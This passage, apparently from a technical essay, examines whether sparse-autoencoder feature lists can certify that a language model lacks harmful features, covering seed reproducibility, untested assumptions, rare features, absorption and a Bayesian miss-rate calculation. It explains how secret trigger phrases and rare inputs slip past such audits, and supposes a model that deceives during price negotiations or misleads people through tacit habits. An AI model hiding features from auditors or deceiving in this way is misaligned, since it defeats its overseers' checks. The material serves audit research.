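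Reliable recovery would give the same features on every run, so an auditor can test for it by training a second SAE from a different random seed.

Nelson and colleagues match the atoms of two SAEs by direction. For each input, they divide the number of atoms active in both SAEs by the number active in either. They tried this on noiseless synthetic data built from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, and on Pythia-160M, with SAEs of the same size.

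| Kind of SAE | Code overlap, synthetic data | Code overlap, Pythia-160M | Squared error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| Also penalised for poor RIP | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| Also refines its code in several steps | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

On the synthetic data, the multistep SAE produced almost exactly the same codes on every run. Its reconstruction error, roughly 3% of an activation's length, was still above the theorem's limit, so runs can agree even when the conditions that guarantee agreement aren't met. On Pythia, the same design was the least reproducible of the four. An overlap of 0.375 means that when one run has 40 atoms active, only about 22 of their counterparts are active in the other.

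The multistep SAE also had the smallest error on Pythia. Nelson and colleagues infer from this that the main obstacle is optimisation, meaning that the design is flexible enough but training doesn't reliably find the best solution. They add that the SAEs may be too small. A third possibility is that Pythia's activations lack the structure built into the synthetic data, in which case better training would not help. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

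Earlier work had already found that the atoms themselves often differ between SAEs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They matched atoms between SAEs in two ways, by the directions that an SAE uses to detect features and by those it uses to rebuild the activation. They counted an atom as shared if both methods gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Two SAEs with about 33,000 atoms on Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and two with 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, shared 30%. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

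Some of these unshared atoms had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest partner in a second run responded to fragments of longer words. An auditor who trained only the second SAE would not have had the Supreme Court feature in their list of features.

Other researchers have reached more favorable conclusions, partly because they used a different measure. Nelson and colleagues report that a 2025 position paper by Song and colleagues, urging the field to prioritize feature consistency, found TopK SAEs stable when judged by the cosine similarity of matched atoms. Nelson and colleagues' own TopK SAEs on Pythia had an average similarity of 0.81 by that measure, but a code overlap of only 0.398. The overlap is more relevant to an auditor who wants to know whether a suspicious feature was active on a particular input.

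The most detailed study of the question, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), used 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 atoms, trained on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of a typical SAE's atoms reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. More training reduced the unstable group, which levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens. The unstable atoms were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often responded to surface details such as punctuation or pieces of words. They also contributed less to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Their instability therefore matters less to someone summarising what the model usually does than to an auditor, who may be looking for a feature that is rarely active and so contributes little on average. A survey, *Understanding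 AI from the Inside* (2026), reports lower stability in general, with often fewer than half of an SAE's features surviving a change of seed.

Some of the disagreement comes from training on too little data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features closely matched those of the large-data SAE after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to its final quality. The paper also proves that the features converge with enough data, but the proof requires that all the best possible SAEs have the same features. If they don't, more data will not make the runs agree.

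### What disagreement refutes

If two runs of equal size share 30% of their atoms, they cannot both have recovered exactly the true set of features. Both could still include every true feature, if all the true features are among the shared atoms and the rest are spurious. For the Llama SAEs, the layer would then have at most about 39,000 features. Some unshared atoms have clear meanings, which is evidence against this, but the overlap figure alone does not rule it out.

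One-to-one matching can also make two lists look more different than they are. If one run splits a feature that the other run keeps as one, at least one of the resulting features will have no match, even though both lists still cover the same concept.

Even when disagreement refutes recovery, the auditor can't tell from it which assumption was wrong, or whether training failed to find a good solution. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between their runs to training, since the loss has many local optima. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activations rather than an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

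The network may have definite features even if different SAE runs recover different ones. Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly on every run, while an atom for one of the 20 had about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. The features in the plane were as real as the rest, but they were too close together for sparsity to determine them. The runs still tended to recover the same plane.

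Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2, where the unstable atoms from different runs cover much the same region of activation space. The researchers say they have not shown that this explains every unstable atom. Where it does, an auditor might be able to say that a group of runs found the same region, without being able to list the features inside it.

### How runs can agree on a wrong answer

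A bias that the runs share can also make them agree, which weakens agreement as evidence of recovery. We saw this earlier with methods that can return only perpendicular directions, such as principal component analysis. An SAE has biases too, and one comes from the number of atoms the auditor allows per input.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has a feature for pets, one for dogs and one for cats. Let these be three perpendicular directions. If "pet" and "dog" are equally strong in a text about a dog, and "pet" and "cat" in a text about a cat, the activations are multiples of

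(1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1).

The true codes have two active features each. An auditor who allows only one atom per input will get an SAE with one atom along (1, 1, 0) and another along (1, 0, 1). This SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly but has no atom for pets in general. Retraining it will give the same two atoms every time.

A mistake like this may be detectable, because the two learned atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.5 while the true features are perpendicular. According to Peng and colleagues, Chanin and colleagues showed that a wrong sparsity setting produces correlated atoms, and suggested adjusting the setting until the atoms are close to perpendicular. *Sparse but Wrong*, a 2025 paper by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, examines how an incorrect number of active atoms leads to incorrect features. In Peng and colleagues' own SAEs, the median similarity between atoms for words beginning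 with particular letters fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of about 33,000 atoms with 64 active to 0.008 in one of 131,000 atoms with 128 active.

On this basis they suspect that the sparsity penalty was too strong in the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, whose atoms for the Golden Gate Bridge and nearby landmarks point in similar directions. They may be right, but they are assuming that the network's real features are nearly perpendicular. If the model itself represents Alcatraz and the Golden Gate Bridge along similar directions, an auditor who tunes the SAE until its atoms are perpendicular will make it describe the model's features less accurately.

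SAEs may also agree because they started training from the same point. Earlier researchers had matched features between SAEs on adjacent layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, with encouraging results. Paulo and Belrose then learned from Google DeepMind that those SAEs had all started from the same random seed, and concluded that the matches probably depended on this. The effect could be large, since Korznikov and colleagues observed that atoms tend to stay near where they start. If two atoms each keep a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the same starting direction, and otherwise drift independently, their similarity to each other will be about 0.72, which is above the usual threshold of 0.7 for a match.

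Stability also depends on the type of SAE. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with an older sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the code, 81% of atoms were stable and only 0.3% unstable. These SAEs explained 83% of the variance with about 62 atoms active, while TopK SAEs explained 89% with 64. An auditor who chose the method with the most reproducible features would pick the older one, but its features might be reproducible because the penalty has a single best solution, which need not match the features the network uses.

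Researchers can test for some of these biases by training SAEs on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the result. They had a language model explain a sample of atoms and scored how well each explanation predicted when its atom was active. In the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The atoms from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens and, unlike those from trained networks, did not become more abstract in later layers. Heap and colleagues suggest that text may already have a sparse structure, which a random network preserves. So an auditor cannot take a dictionary full of readable atoms as evidence that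 the SAE has found something the model learned.

Agreement between runs does better on this test. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable atoms fell sharply, leaving most unstable, although many still had convincing explanations. The architecture and the statistics of the text therefore can't fully explain stability in the trained model. This seems to be the best evidence that agreement is informative. But the control only addresses biases that would also appear in a random network. The mistake with the pet feature depends on the trained network having features for pets and dogs, so a random network would not reveal it.

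### Assumptions that no test reaches

All the recovery theorems assume that activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of features. On its own, this assumption can't be contradicted by any finite collection of activations. Given a million activations, a dictionary of a million atoms, one along each activation, reconstructs everything perfectly with one atom per input. Such a dictionary would be useless, but it satisfies the assumption. The assumption becomes testable only if the auditor also limits the size of the dictionary, and nobody knows what limit would be right for a language model.

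The true number of active features is similarly hard to check. A poor reconstruction with 40 atoms per input may mean that the network uses 60, that the dictionary is too small, or that the activations are not sums of this kind. Allowing more atoms reduces the error in all three cases, so a lower error doesn't show which one is true. Correlations between atoms offer a hint, as we have seen, but only if we assume what the true angles are.

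None of the checks described so far can detect a feature that is active only on inputs outside the sample. Such a feature contributes nothing to the sampled activations, so the reconstruction error, the eigenvalues and the agreement between runs are the same whether or not the network has it. An auditor who runs these checks on ordinary text therefore learns nothing about behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger phrase.

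### Three predictions about embedding models

Scientists often believe in things they can't observe because a theory that includes them has made surprising predictions that came true. Peng and colleagues try to justify belief in true features, which they call atomic features, in the same way. They prove that if the features exist and the inputs are varied enough, a well-trained SAE that is too small to hold all of them still recovers the most common ones. From this they derive three predictions, which they think contradict the conventional view that SAE features are unstable and split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows.

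They tested these on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, which other software can use to find texts with similar meanings. The researchers embedded 90 million texts and trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on the vectors.

The first prediction is that many features of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. Of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron matched a direction in all five larger dictionaries with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When the researchers matched features by the inputs that activated them rather than by direction, the figures were about 60% and 66%. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAE features are not canonical units because they vary with the size of the dictionary. The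 two results are partly compatible, since about 30% of the directions did not persist, but more persisted than that argument would suggest.

SAEs trained on different texts should also share the features that are common in both. Peng and colleagues used five training sets, including one drawn from datasets based on Wikipedia and another that excluded them. Pairs of SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal components from the same pairs of datasets matched in at most 15% of cases, with a median of 1%, so not every method gives similar directions on these texts. But principal components are a fairly weak baseline, because they have to be perpendicular and are known to shift with the data.

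The last prediction is that a large enough SAE should recover both broad features and the narrower ones beneath them. The researchers checked this with places, biological species and the first letters of words, and recovery was best at the two largest sizes for every level of all three hierarchies. In the SAE with 512 atoms, the feature for words beginning with "a" was active on 96% of the test words beginning with "ab". This fell to 24% at 2,048 atoms, because narrower atoms had taken over, and rose back to 95% at 131,072.

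A feature vanishing and then returning is some evidence for a theory that predicted it. But the larger SAEs also had more atoms active per input, 128 instead of 32, and the dip disappeared when the researchers gave the smaller SAEs the same limit as the largest. They conclude that feature splitting may mainly result from too tight a limit on active atoms.

An auditor of a chatbot would examine activations from a model that generates text one token at a time. None of these tests used such activations, which Peng and colleagues name as a natural next step.

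### How much the successes should count

Successful predictions do raise the credibility of an assumption that nobody can test directly, and this is the best reply to the complaint that agreement proves nothing. How much they raise it depends on how likely the same results would have been if the assumption were false. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds on the assumption before the tests by the ratio

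(chance of these results if it is true) / (chance of these results if it is false).

The numerator of this fraction is at most 1, so the ratio is at most 1 divided by the denominator. If the results had a one-in-four chance of occurring without atomic features, they can multiply the odds that the features are atomic by at most four.

Peng and colleagues do not attach probabilities to their predictions, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that before seeing the results, an auditor gives the assumption a 20% chance of being true (odds of 1 to 4), and thinks results this good had an 80% chance if it is true.

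| Chance of the results if the assumption is false | Odds multiplied by | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.3 | 25% |
| 40% | 2 | 33% |
| 20% | 4 | 50% |
| 5% | 16 | 80% |

The three successful predictions are not independent evidence, because they involve the same two models, largely the same texts and the same way of training SAEs. If each multiplied the odds by four, treating them as independent would multiply the odds by 64 and leave the auditor overconfident at 94%. A single rival explanation could account for most of the results. Perhaps many kinds of text share common subjects, and any method that looks for sparse codes gives the most common subjects their own directions. These directions would then persist across sizes and datasets even if the rest of each vector did not divide into features.

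Another finding by Peng and colleagues fits this explanation as well as it fits theirs. Their largest SAEs on Gemini and Nemotron shared about 11,000 features, judging by when the features were active. These included features for mechanical bearings, comments in source code, and trade tariffs, all of which are things that texts are about.

The predictions were also not very precise. The theory predicts that "many" features persist, but the theorem contains an unspecified constant, and the share of the dictionary it covers shrinks as the dictionary grows. For example, if the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, the guarantee for an SAE with 4,096 atoms covers on the order of √4,096 = 64 features. About 2,900 directions persisted, or 70%, but the theory did not predict that figure and would also have been consistent with 30%. For these reasons, the last row of the table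 seems hard to defend, and the embedding models probably belong somewhere between the first and third rows.

For the activations inside a text-generating model, the auditor has to discount the result again and also count the evidence against a single set of true features. If a 30% overlap between seeds on Llama 3 8B is twice as likely without such a set as with one, it halves the odds that the set exists and cancels the gain in the second row. Those SAEs may well have been undertrained or had the wrong sparsity. In that case, the low overlap does not count heavily against the theory, but a high one should not count heavily for it either, unless the auditor has reason to think that the training and sparsity were right.

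Being certain that atomic features exist would not give an auditor a complete list of them. According to Peng and colleagues' theory, an SAE with fewer atoms than there are features is guaranteed to recover only the most common features, so the auditor should expect rare ones to be missing.

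## If the assumptions hold, is the list of features complete?

Even if an auditor were certain that the theorems' assumptions hold, the theorems would guarantee much less than an exclusion audit requires. The audit works only if the SAE's list contains every harmful feature and the auditor recognises those features when reading it.

### Common features come first

An auditor's SAE may well be too small to hold all of the model's features. Peng and colleagues cover this case with the recovery principle, the theorem from which they derived their three predictions. Let a feature's frequency, p, be the share of inputs on which it is active. Rank the features from the most to the least common, and let T(m) be the total frequency of all the features after the first m. An SAE with m atoms then recovers every feature for which

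p ≥ C · T(m),

where C is a constant that depends on neither the size of the SAE nor the number of features. To recover a feature, the SAE must have an atom that points in nearly the same direction and is active on nearly the same inputs.

The theorem assumes that exactly K features are active on every input and that the SAE may use K atoms. The features' strengths must vary over their whole range, and for any two features, each must appear without the other at least a fixed share of the time. Training must also have brought the error to within a constant factor of the lowest possible for an SAE of that size.

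The proof works because representing a common feature badly causes a large average error. A dictionary of the m most common true atoms makes errors only on inputs that contain one of the other features, so if strengths lie between 0 and 1, its average squared error is at most K · T(m). A well-trained SAE can't do much worse than that. But an SAE that represented some feature badly would make errors on many of the inputs where the feature is active, so its average error would be at least some multiple of p. If p is large enough compared with T(m), these two limits contradict each other, so the SAE must have the feature. If the feature is rare, the limits are compatible, and the SAE may or may not have it.

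How many features this covers depends on how quickly their frequencies fall. Suppose the frequencies are proportional to 1/rank², and set C to 1 for illustration. The sum of 1/rank² over all ranks above m is about 1/m, so the condition becomes

1/rank² ≥ 1/m, or rank ≤ √m.

The largest SAEs that Peng and colleagues trained had 131,072 atoms, and √131,072 is about 362. The theorem therefore covers only the 362 most common features and gives no guarantee about the other 130,710 atoms. If the most common feature were active on every input, the 362nd would be active on about one in 131,000. A harmful feature active on one input in a billion would rank about 31,600th, and the guarantee would cover it only in an SAE with a billion atoms.

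Other assumptions about the frequencies and about C give different numbers for an SAE of the same size:

| Frequencies proportional to | Features guaranteed if C = 1 | Features guaranteed if C = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/rank^1.5 | 32 | 1 |
| 1/rank² | 362 | 36 |
| 1/rank³ | 3,251 | 700 |

Even C = 100 is a very generous assumption. Peng and colleagues don't give a value for C, but following their proof with eight features active per input gives more than 10¹⁸⁰. With a constant that large, the guarantee covers no features in any SAE that anyone could train.

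They acknowledge that the guarantees are "fairly weak", and their simulations suggest that SAEs recover a much larger share of the features in practice than the bound guarantees. They generated data from 4,096 known features in 512 dimensions, with eight active at a time, and trained SAEs of several sizes on about a billion examples each. In one setting, where the weights that controlled how often features appeared fell as 1/rank^1.6, about 94–96% of the features in each SAE had a counterpart in every larger one, judging by when they were active. One possible reason for the gap between the bound and the simulations is that the proof has to cover every dictionary with a low enough error, including ones that training is unlikely to produce.

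If the assumptions hold, an auditor can reasonably expect an SAE to find many more than 362 features. But this expectation comes from experiments, and the theorem adds little to it. The simulations did not test very rare features, since even the rarest one must have come up thousands of times during training. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports a negative result on synthetic data of the same general kind, and presents it as a measure of the gap between what sparse coding could recover in principle and what SAEs find.

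### Features that never appeared in the sample

Collecting more activations helps with rare features, but only up to a point. If a feature is active on a share p of tokens, the chance that it is absent from n independent tokens is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

The probability that a feature with frequency p never appears in n tokens falls to about 5% when np = 3. So if a feature never appears in the sample, the auditor can be 95% confident that its frequency is below 3/n. For a sample of a billion tokens, the limit is 3 per billion. A popular model might process ten trillion tokens in use, and a feature at the limit would be active on 30,000 of them. The true number could be zero, but the auditor can't determine that from the sample. To lower the limit to one token in ten trillion, the auditor would need a sample of thirty trillion tokens, three times as many as the model would process in use.

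The calculation is also too optimistic because it treats tokens as independent. Tokens from the same document tend to be about the same thing, so the number of documents may be a better measure of sample size. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a billion tokens is a million documents, and the limit becomes 3 documents per million. Ten billion conversations of the same length could then include up to 30,000 in which the feature is active, perhaps on many tokens in each.

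Moreover, the 95% applies to a single feature chosen in advance. If a model has a million features that are each active on 3 tokens per billion, about 50,000 of them will be missing from the sample. Even a feature that appears three times in a billion tokens will probably not get an atom, because it makes almost no difference to the SAE's loss.

### When the inputs change

The limit of 3/n applies to text like the sample. On other text, the same feature could be active far more often. Suppose that a feature is active on 1% of the tokens in logs from automated purchasing, and that these logs make up one in ten million of the sample's tokens. The feature's expected frequency in the sample is one in a billion, so it has a 37% chance of not appearing in a billion tokens. If a company later deploys the model for purchasing, and such logs make up a tenth of the text it processes, the feature will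 be active on one token in a thousand. Over ten trillion tokens, it will be active on ten billion, compared with the 30,000 that the auditor thought was the limit.

Nobody in that example was trying to defeat the audit. A secret trigger phrase is worse, because it may be absent from any sample of ordinary text, yet anyone who knows it can use it in every conversation. The recovery principle has the same weakness, since it ranks features by how often they occur in the SAE's training inputs.

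SAEs seem to miss structure in unfamiliar text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) tested SAEs trained on web text on other datasets, looking for signs of structure they had failed to represent. The clearest signs were in computer code and involved atoms that responded to whitespace there but to formatting or byte-level details in web text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to compare SAEs trained on clinical text with Google's general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. The general SAEs left more of the model's activations unexplained, including some linear structure that an SAE could in principle have represented. An auditor who knows how a model will be used can reduce the problem by sampling text from that use.

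### What the reconstruction leaves out

If activations are exactly sums of features, an SAE with the right features and strengths would reconstruct them perfectly. Any error means that the SAE lacks some features or has the wrong directions or strengths for others. The proof of the recovery principle guarantees recovery of a feature only if its frequency is at least some constant times the SAE's average squared error. If strengths are between 0 and 1 and the constant is 1, an error of 0.01 limits the guarantee to features active on at least 1% of inputs. To cover a feature active on one input in a million, the error would have to be at most one millionth.

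Explained variance is a poor guide for the same reason. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a million, and its magnitude there equals the length of a typical activation vector. It accounts for about a millionth of the total squared length of the activations, so an SAE that explains 99.99% of the variance could still miss a hundred such features. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also points out that two SAEs with equal error can preserve different information.

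In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the part of activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct, using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear map from the original activation explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in this error, depending on the SAE. This suggests that the SAEs mostly failed to learn large regions of activation space. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

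By contrast, the remainder, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the SAEs grew, provided the number of active atoms stayed the same. When the researchers trained new SAEs on the nonlinear error, the reconstructions were worse and the atoms harder to interpret than for the linear part, so the nonlinear error probably contains fewer undiscovered features. But it still affected the model's predictions in proportion to its size.

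*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns against concluding that part of the error will remain however large SAEs become. Researchers infer a permanent error by extending a fitted curve beyond the sizes that anyone has measured, and the curve does not prove that every method must have such an error. Still, a permanent error has a plausible cause. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that if variation is spread evenly over many dimensions, a fixed number of active atoms captures a share of it that shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. For example, if the variation is Gaussian and spread evenly over 1,000 perpendicular directions, the 40 strongest directions on a typical input account for only about 24% of it.

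Variation of that kind would violate the assumption that activations are sparse sums of features. An auditor who grants the assumption therefore has to attribute the whole error to the SAE and admit that the SAE may be missing a lot. The errors are still substantial on newer models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports residuals for Gemma 3 4B of 0.28 with 32 active atoms and 0.22 with 128, and treats errors of this size as small. That may be fair for showing that activations are roughly sparse, but an exclusion auditor needs to know what the residual contains.

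### Atoms that are silent when they should be active

Even if a feature has an atom, the atom may be inactive on some inputs where the feature is present. The pressure that merged the features for pets and dogs in the earlier example can cause this too. Suppose texts about algebra equally activate a feature for mathematics, (1, 0), and one for algebra, (0, 1). An SAE whose second atom points along (1, 1) needs one atom for these texts instead of two. Its atom for mathematics will then respond to texts about geometry and calculus but not to those about algebra.

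Chanin and colleagues studied this effect, called feature absorption, in a 2024 paper. The penalty on active atoms encourages absorption whenever one feature implies another, and such implications seem common. In their largest SAE on Gemini Embedding 2, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which a broad atom was usually active when a narrower one was.

Absorption could badly mislead an auditor. If a model deceives people every time it negotiates a price and only occasionally at other times, an atom for price negotiation could absorb the feature for deception. That atom would activate only on texts about haggling, so the auditor would label it harmless. The atom for deception would not activate on those texts, even though they are where the model deceives most reliably.

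Something similar can happen if the dictionary lacks the narrow feature. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* shows that if a model's feature for labradors is active only when its feature for dogs is, the best dictionary with an atom for dogs but none for labradors must have its dog atom tilted towards the labrador direction. This holds even if the model's directions for dogs and labradors are perpendicular. A harmful feature could therefore be present in an auditor's list only as a slight tilt in the atom for a broader feature.

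There are remedies, at least in theory. Peng and colleagues prove a second version of the recovery principle for families of features, each with one broad feature and two narrower ones. An SAE with m atoms identifies when each of the three features is active if the family's frequency is at least a constant times the total frequency of all families after the first m/3. In the earlier example, with frequencies falling as 1/rank² and a constant of 1, an SAE with 131,072 atoms is guaranteed to get about 209 families right. Researchers have also designed nested dictionaries, often called Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first atoms have to reconstruct the activations without the rest. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* reports that earlier work on synthetic features found that these reduce absorption.

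Absorption is one reason an atom can fail to activate on texts similar to those that usually activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define an atom's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on such texts. For each atom, they gave a language model 15 text snippets that activated the atom, asked for ten new ones with the same properties, and counted how many of the new snippets activated it. They tested an SAE with about a million atoms on Gemma 2 2B.

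Most atoms did well. But of 1,347 atoms that scored highly for interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poorly written texts don't seem to explain this. Human judges, who didn't know where the texts came from, rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate their atoms as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate them.

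The average also fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 atoms to 0.85–0.87 with a million, and Matryoshka SAEs showed the same decline. This is a problem for an auditor, who needs a large SAE to reach the rare features. Tian and colleagues could test only atoms that were active at least 15 times in two million tokens and still responded to shortened snippets. These requirements removed 79% of the atoms in the million-atom SAEs, so the scores provide little information about the rare atoms that an auditor may care about most.

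A low score may reflect a flaw in the SAE, or the atom might track a real feature that is narrower than the human judges could see. Either way, an auditor can't infer from an inactive "harmful request" atom that the model doesn't represent the request as harmful.

### From a direction to a meaning

A recovered feature is a direction and a record of when it is active. Someone still has to decide what the feature represents. At one minute per atom, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 283 years to interpret the 34 million atoms in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet. In practice, a language model has to do most of the interpretation, and the recovery theorems don't cover its mistakes.

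People usually interpret an atom by looking for what the texts that activate it have in common. This can go wrong if the atom mixes several features. In one of Peng and colleagues' smaller SAEs, for example, one atom responded to the word "transform" and to questions about the Transformers films. Comparing its direction with the atoms of their largest SAE revealed another component, for change in general, but many texts about change did not activate the atom. An auditor who looked only at the texts that did activate it would have missed that component.

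A larger SAE may separate such mixtures, but some features may have no clear meaning in terms of the text. For example, a computer program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. The texts that activate a network feature with the same job might seem unrelated, and an auditor would have to understand the whole procedure to know what the feature is for. Features can also play different roles in different computations. Researchers have found atoms that helped a small model track whether a noun was singular or plural, although the texts that activated them most strongly suggested something more specific. A single label for each atom would miss these different roles, even if it were accurate on average.

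### Computations without a feature of their own

A deeper objection to enumerative safety is that an auditor can exclude a danger by listing directions only if language models represent everything relevant as directions. Researchers have good evidence that models represent many things this way, but some interpretability researchers think the much stronger claim is probably false.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, chooses its moves partly by searching through possible continuations. It may prefer a move because the positions that follow tend to be better, and although it has to represent its choice somewhere, it needn't represent the reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit, meaning that a system has it through its dispositions to act, without any part encoding it. Animals, for example, behave in ways that promote their reproduction without having that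 goal in mind. A language model might likewise mislead people in pursuit of some end through many small habits, none of which involves a feature for deception or for the end itself.

This argument shows that a complete list of features could fail to reveal a harmful disposition. It doesn't show that language models have such dispositions, and a literal tree search inside one would be surprising. It also does little to undermine a search audit, because if a model has a feature for deception, an auditor can find it and learn from it, whatever other information is tacit in the model.

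A defender of enumerative safety can reply that the list was meant to be only one step in the audit. Elhage and colleagues hoped to show that certain circuits don't exist, and a harmful habit has to be some computation on the model's features. If the auditor had all the features and all the weights between them, that information would include the circuit that produced the habit, even if no single feature revealed it. I think that is right in principle, but the auditor would then have to search for a harmful circuit, which is a much larger task than searching for a harmful feature.

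A dictionary of 131,072 atoms has about 8.6 billion pairs and 375 trillion groups of three. The auditor would need a way to tell harmful groups from harmless ones.

The features would also have to account for the whole computation. When researchers trace circuits with SAEs, some paths run through "error nodes", which stand for whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that this limits how far the features can explain the result. The auditor can't read a circuit that runs through an error node. The recovery theorems also apply to the activations at only one place in the network, but circuits run through many layers, so the auditor would need a complete dictionary for each layer involved.

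### The premises of an exclusion audit

To conclude that a model has no harmful feature of a certain kind, and that it will therefore not cause the corresponding harm, an auditor who relies on a recovery theorem needs all of the following:

1. The activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of features, which meet the theorem's other conditions.
2. Training came close enough to the best possible SAE for the theorem to apply.
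3. The guarantee covers every feature above some known frequency, which requires a usable value for the constant C.
4. Every harmful feature of the kind in question is above that frequency in the SAE's training inputs, even if it matters only in situations that arise after release.
5. The first four premises are true at every layer where such a feature could be.
6. The auditor, or the system that labels the atoms, recognises every harmful feature from its atom, despite absorption, low sensitivity and misleading examples.
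7. The model can't cause the harm without a feature of that kind, for instance through a combination of features that each look harmless.

The theorem connects the first two premises to the third. The fourth premise may be the hardest to defend, because a feature that somebody has hidden or that responds only to unusual situations is likely to be rare in the training inputs.

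## How far can a clean result lower the probability of a hidden harmful feature?

Even if we doubt these premises, an auditor who searches a model for harmful features and finds none has some evidence that the model has none. We can calculate roughly how strong that evidence is.

Vets have a similar problem when a country claims to be free of a cattle disease, because they can't test every animal and no test is perfect. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes how vets estimate the probability that their surveillance would have detected the infection if it were present at a chosen low level. They combine this with a prior probability of infection to get the probability that the country is free of it. *Combining information from surveys of several species* applies the method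 to a fox tapeworm in Sweden, Finland and Norway, using a 50% prior to represent having no information about whether the parasite was there.

An auditor can do the same calculation for a model, but has to allow for the chance that the recovery theorem's assumptions are false.

### The miss rate

Let H mean that the model has a harmful feature of the kind in question, and let A mean that the theorem's assumptions hold. The miss rate is the probability of a clean result when H is true. Since a harmful model either meets the assumptions or doesn't,

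miss rate = P(A|H) × (miss rate if A holds) + P(not A|H) × (miss rate if A fails).

Here P(A|H) is the probability that the assumptions hold in a model that has the harmful feature. The theorem applies only to the miss rate given that A holds. That rate may still be above zero, because the auditor could find the right atom and misread it. The miss rate given that A fails may be well below 100%, because a method can succeed even when its success isn't guaranteed.

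Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a harmful feature after a clean result:

P(H|clean) = P(H) × miss rate / [P(H) × miss rate + P(not H) × P(clean|not H)].

All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that 10% of models like the one under audit have the harmful feature, and that 70% of those meet the assumptions. The audit misses the feature 1% of the time if the assumptions hold and 60% of the time if they fail. When there is nothing to find, it gives a clean result 95% of the time and a false alarm otherwise. Out of 10,000 such models, we would expect:

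| Kind of model | Number of models | Clean results |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful feature, assumptions hold | 700 | 7 |
| Harmful feature, assumptions fail | 300 | 180 |
| No harmful feature | 9,000 | 8,550 |

The audit misses 187 of the 1,000 harmful models. There are 8,737 clean results in total, so a model with a clean result has about a 2.1% chance of being harmful (187 in 8,737). That is a useful reduction from 10%, but 180 of the 187 missed models violate the assumptions, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

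If researchers perfected the theorem and the audit built on it, so that the audit never missed a harmful feature when the assumptions hold, it would catch the other 7 models and lower the probability from 2.14% to 2.06%. A method whose assumptions hold in 95% of harmful models would help much more. It would miss about 40 harmful models instead of 187, and the probability after a clean result would be 0.46%.

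| Change to the example | Miss rate | Probability of a harmful feature after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 2.14% |
| No misses when the assumptions hold | 18.0% | 2.06% |
| Assumptions hold in 95% of harmful models | 3.95% | 0.46% |
| Only 20% missed when the assumptions fail | 6.7% | 0.78% |

### When the difference changes a decision

Suppose the developer will release the model only if the probability of a harmful feature is below 1%. A threshold like this can come from comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. If releasing a harmful model is 99 times as bad as holding back a harmless one, then release has the lower expected cost when

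99 × P(H|clean) < 1 − P(H|clean),

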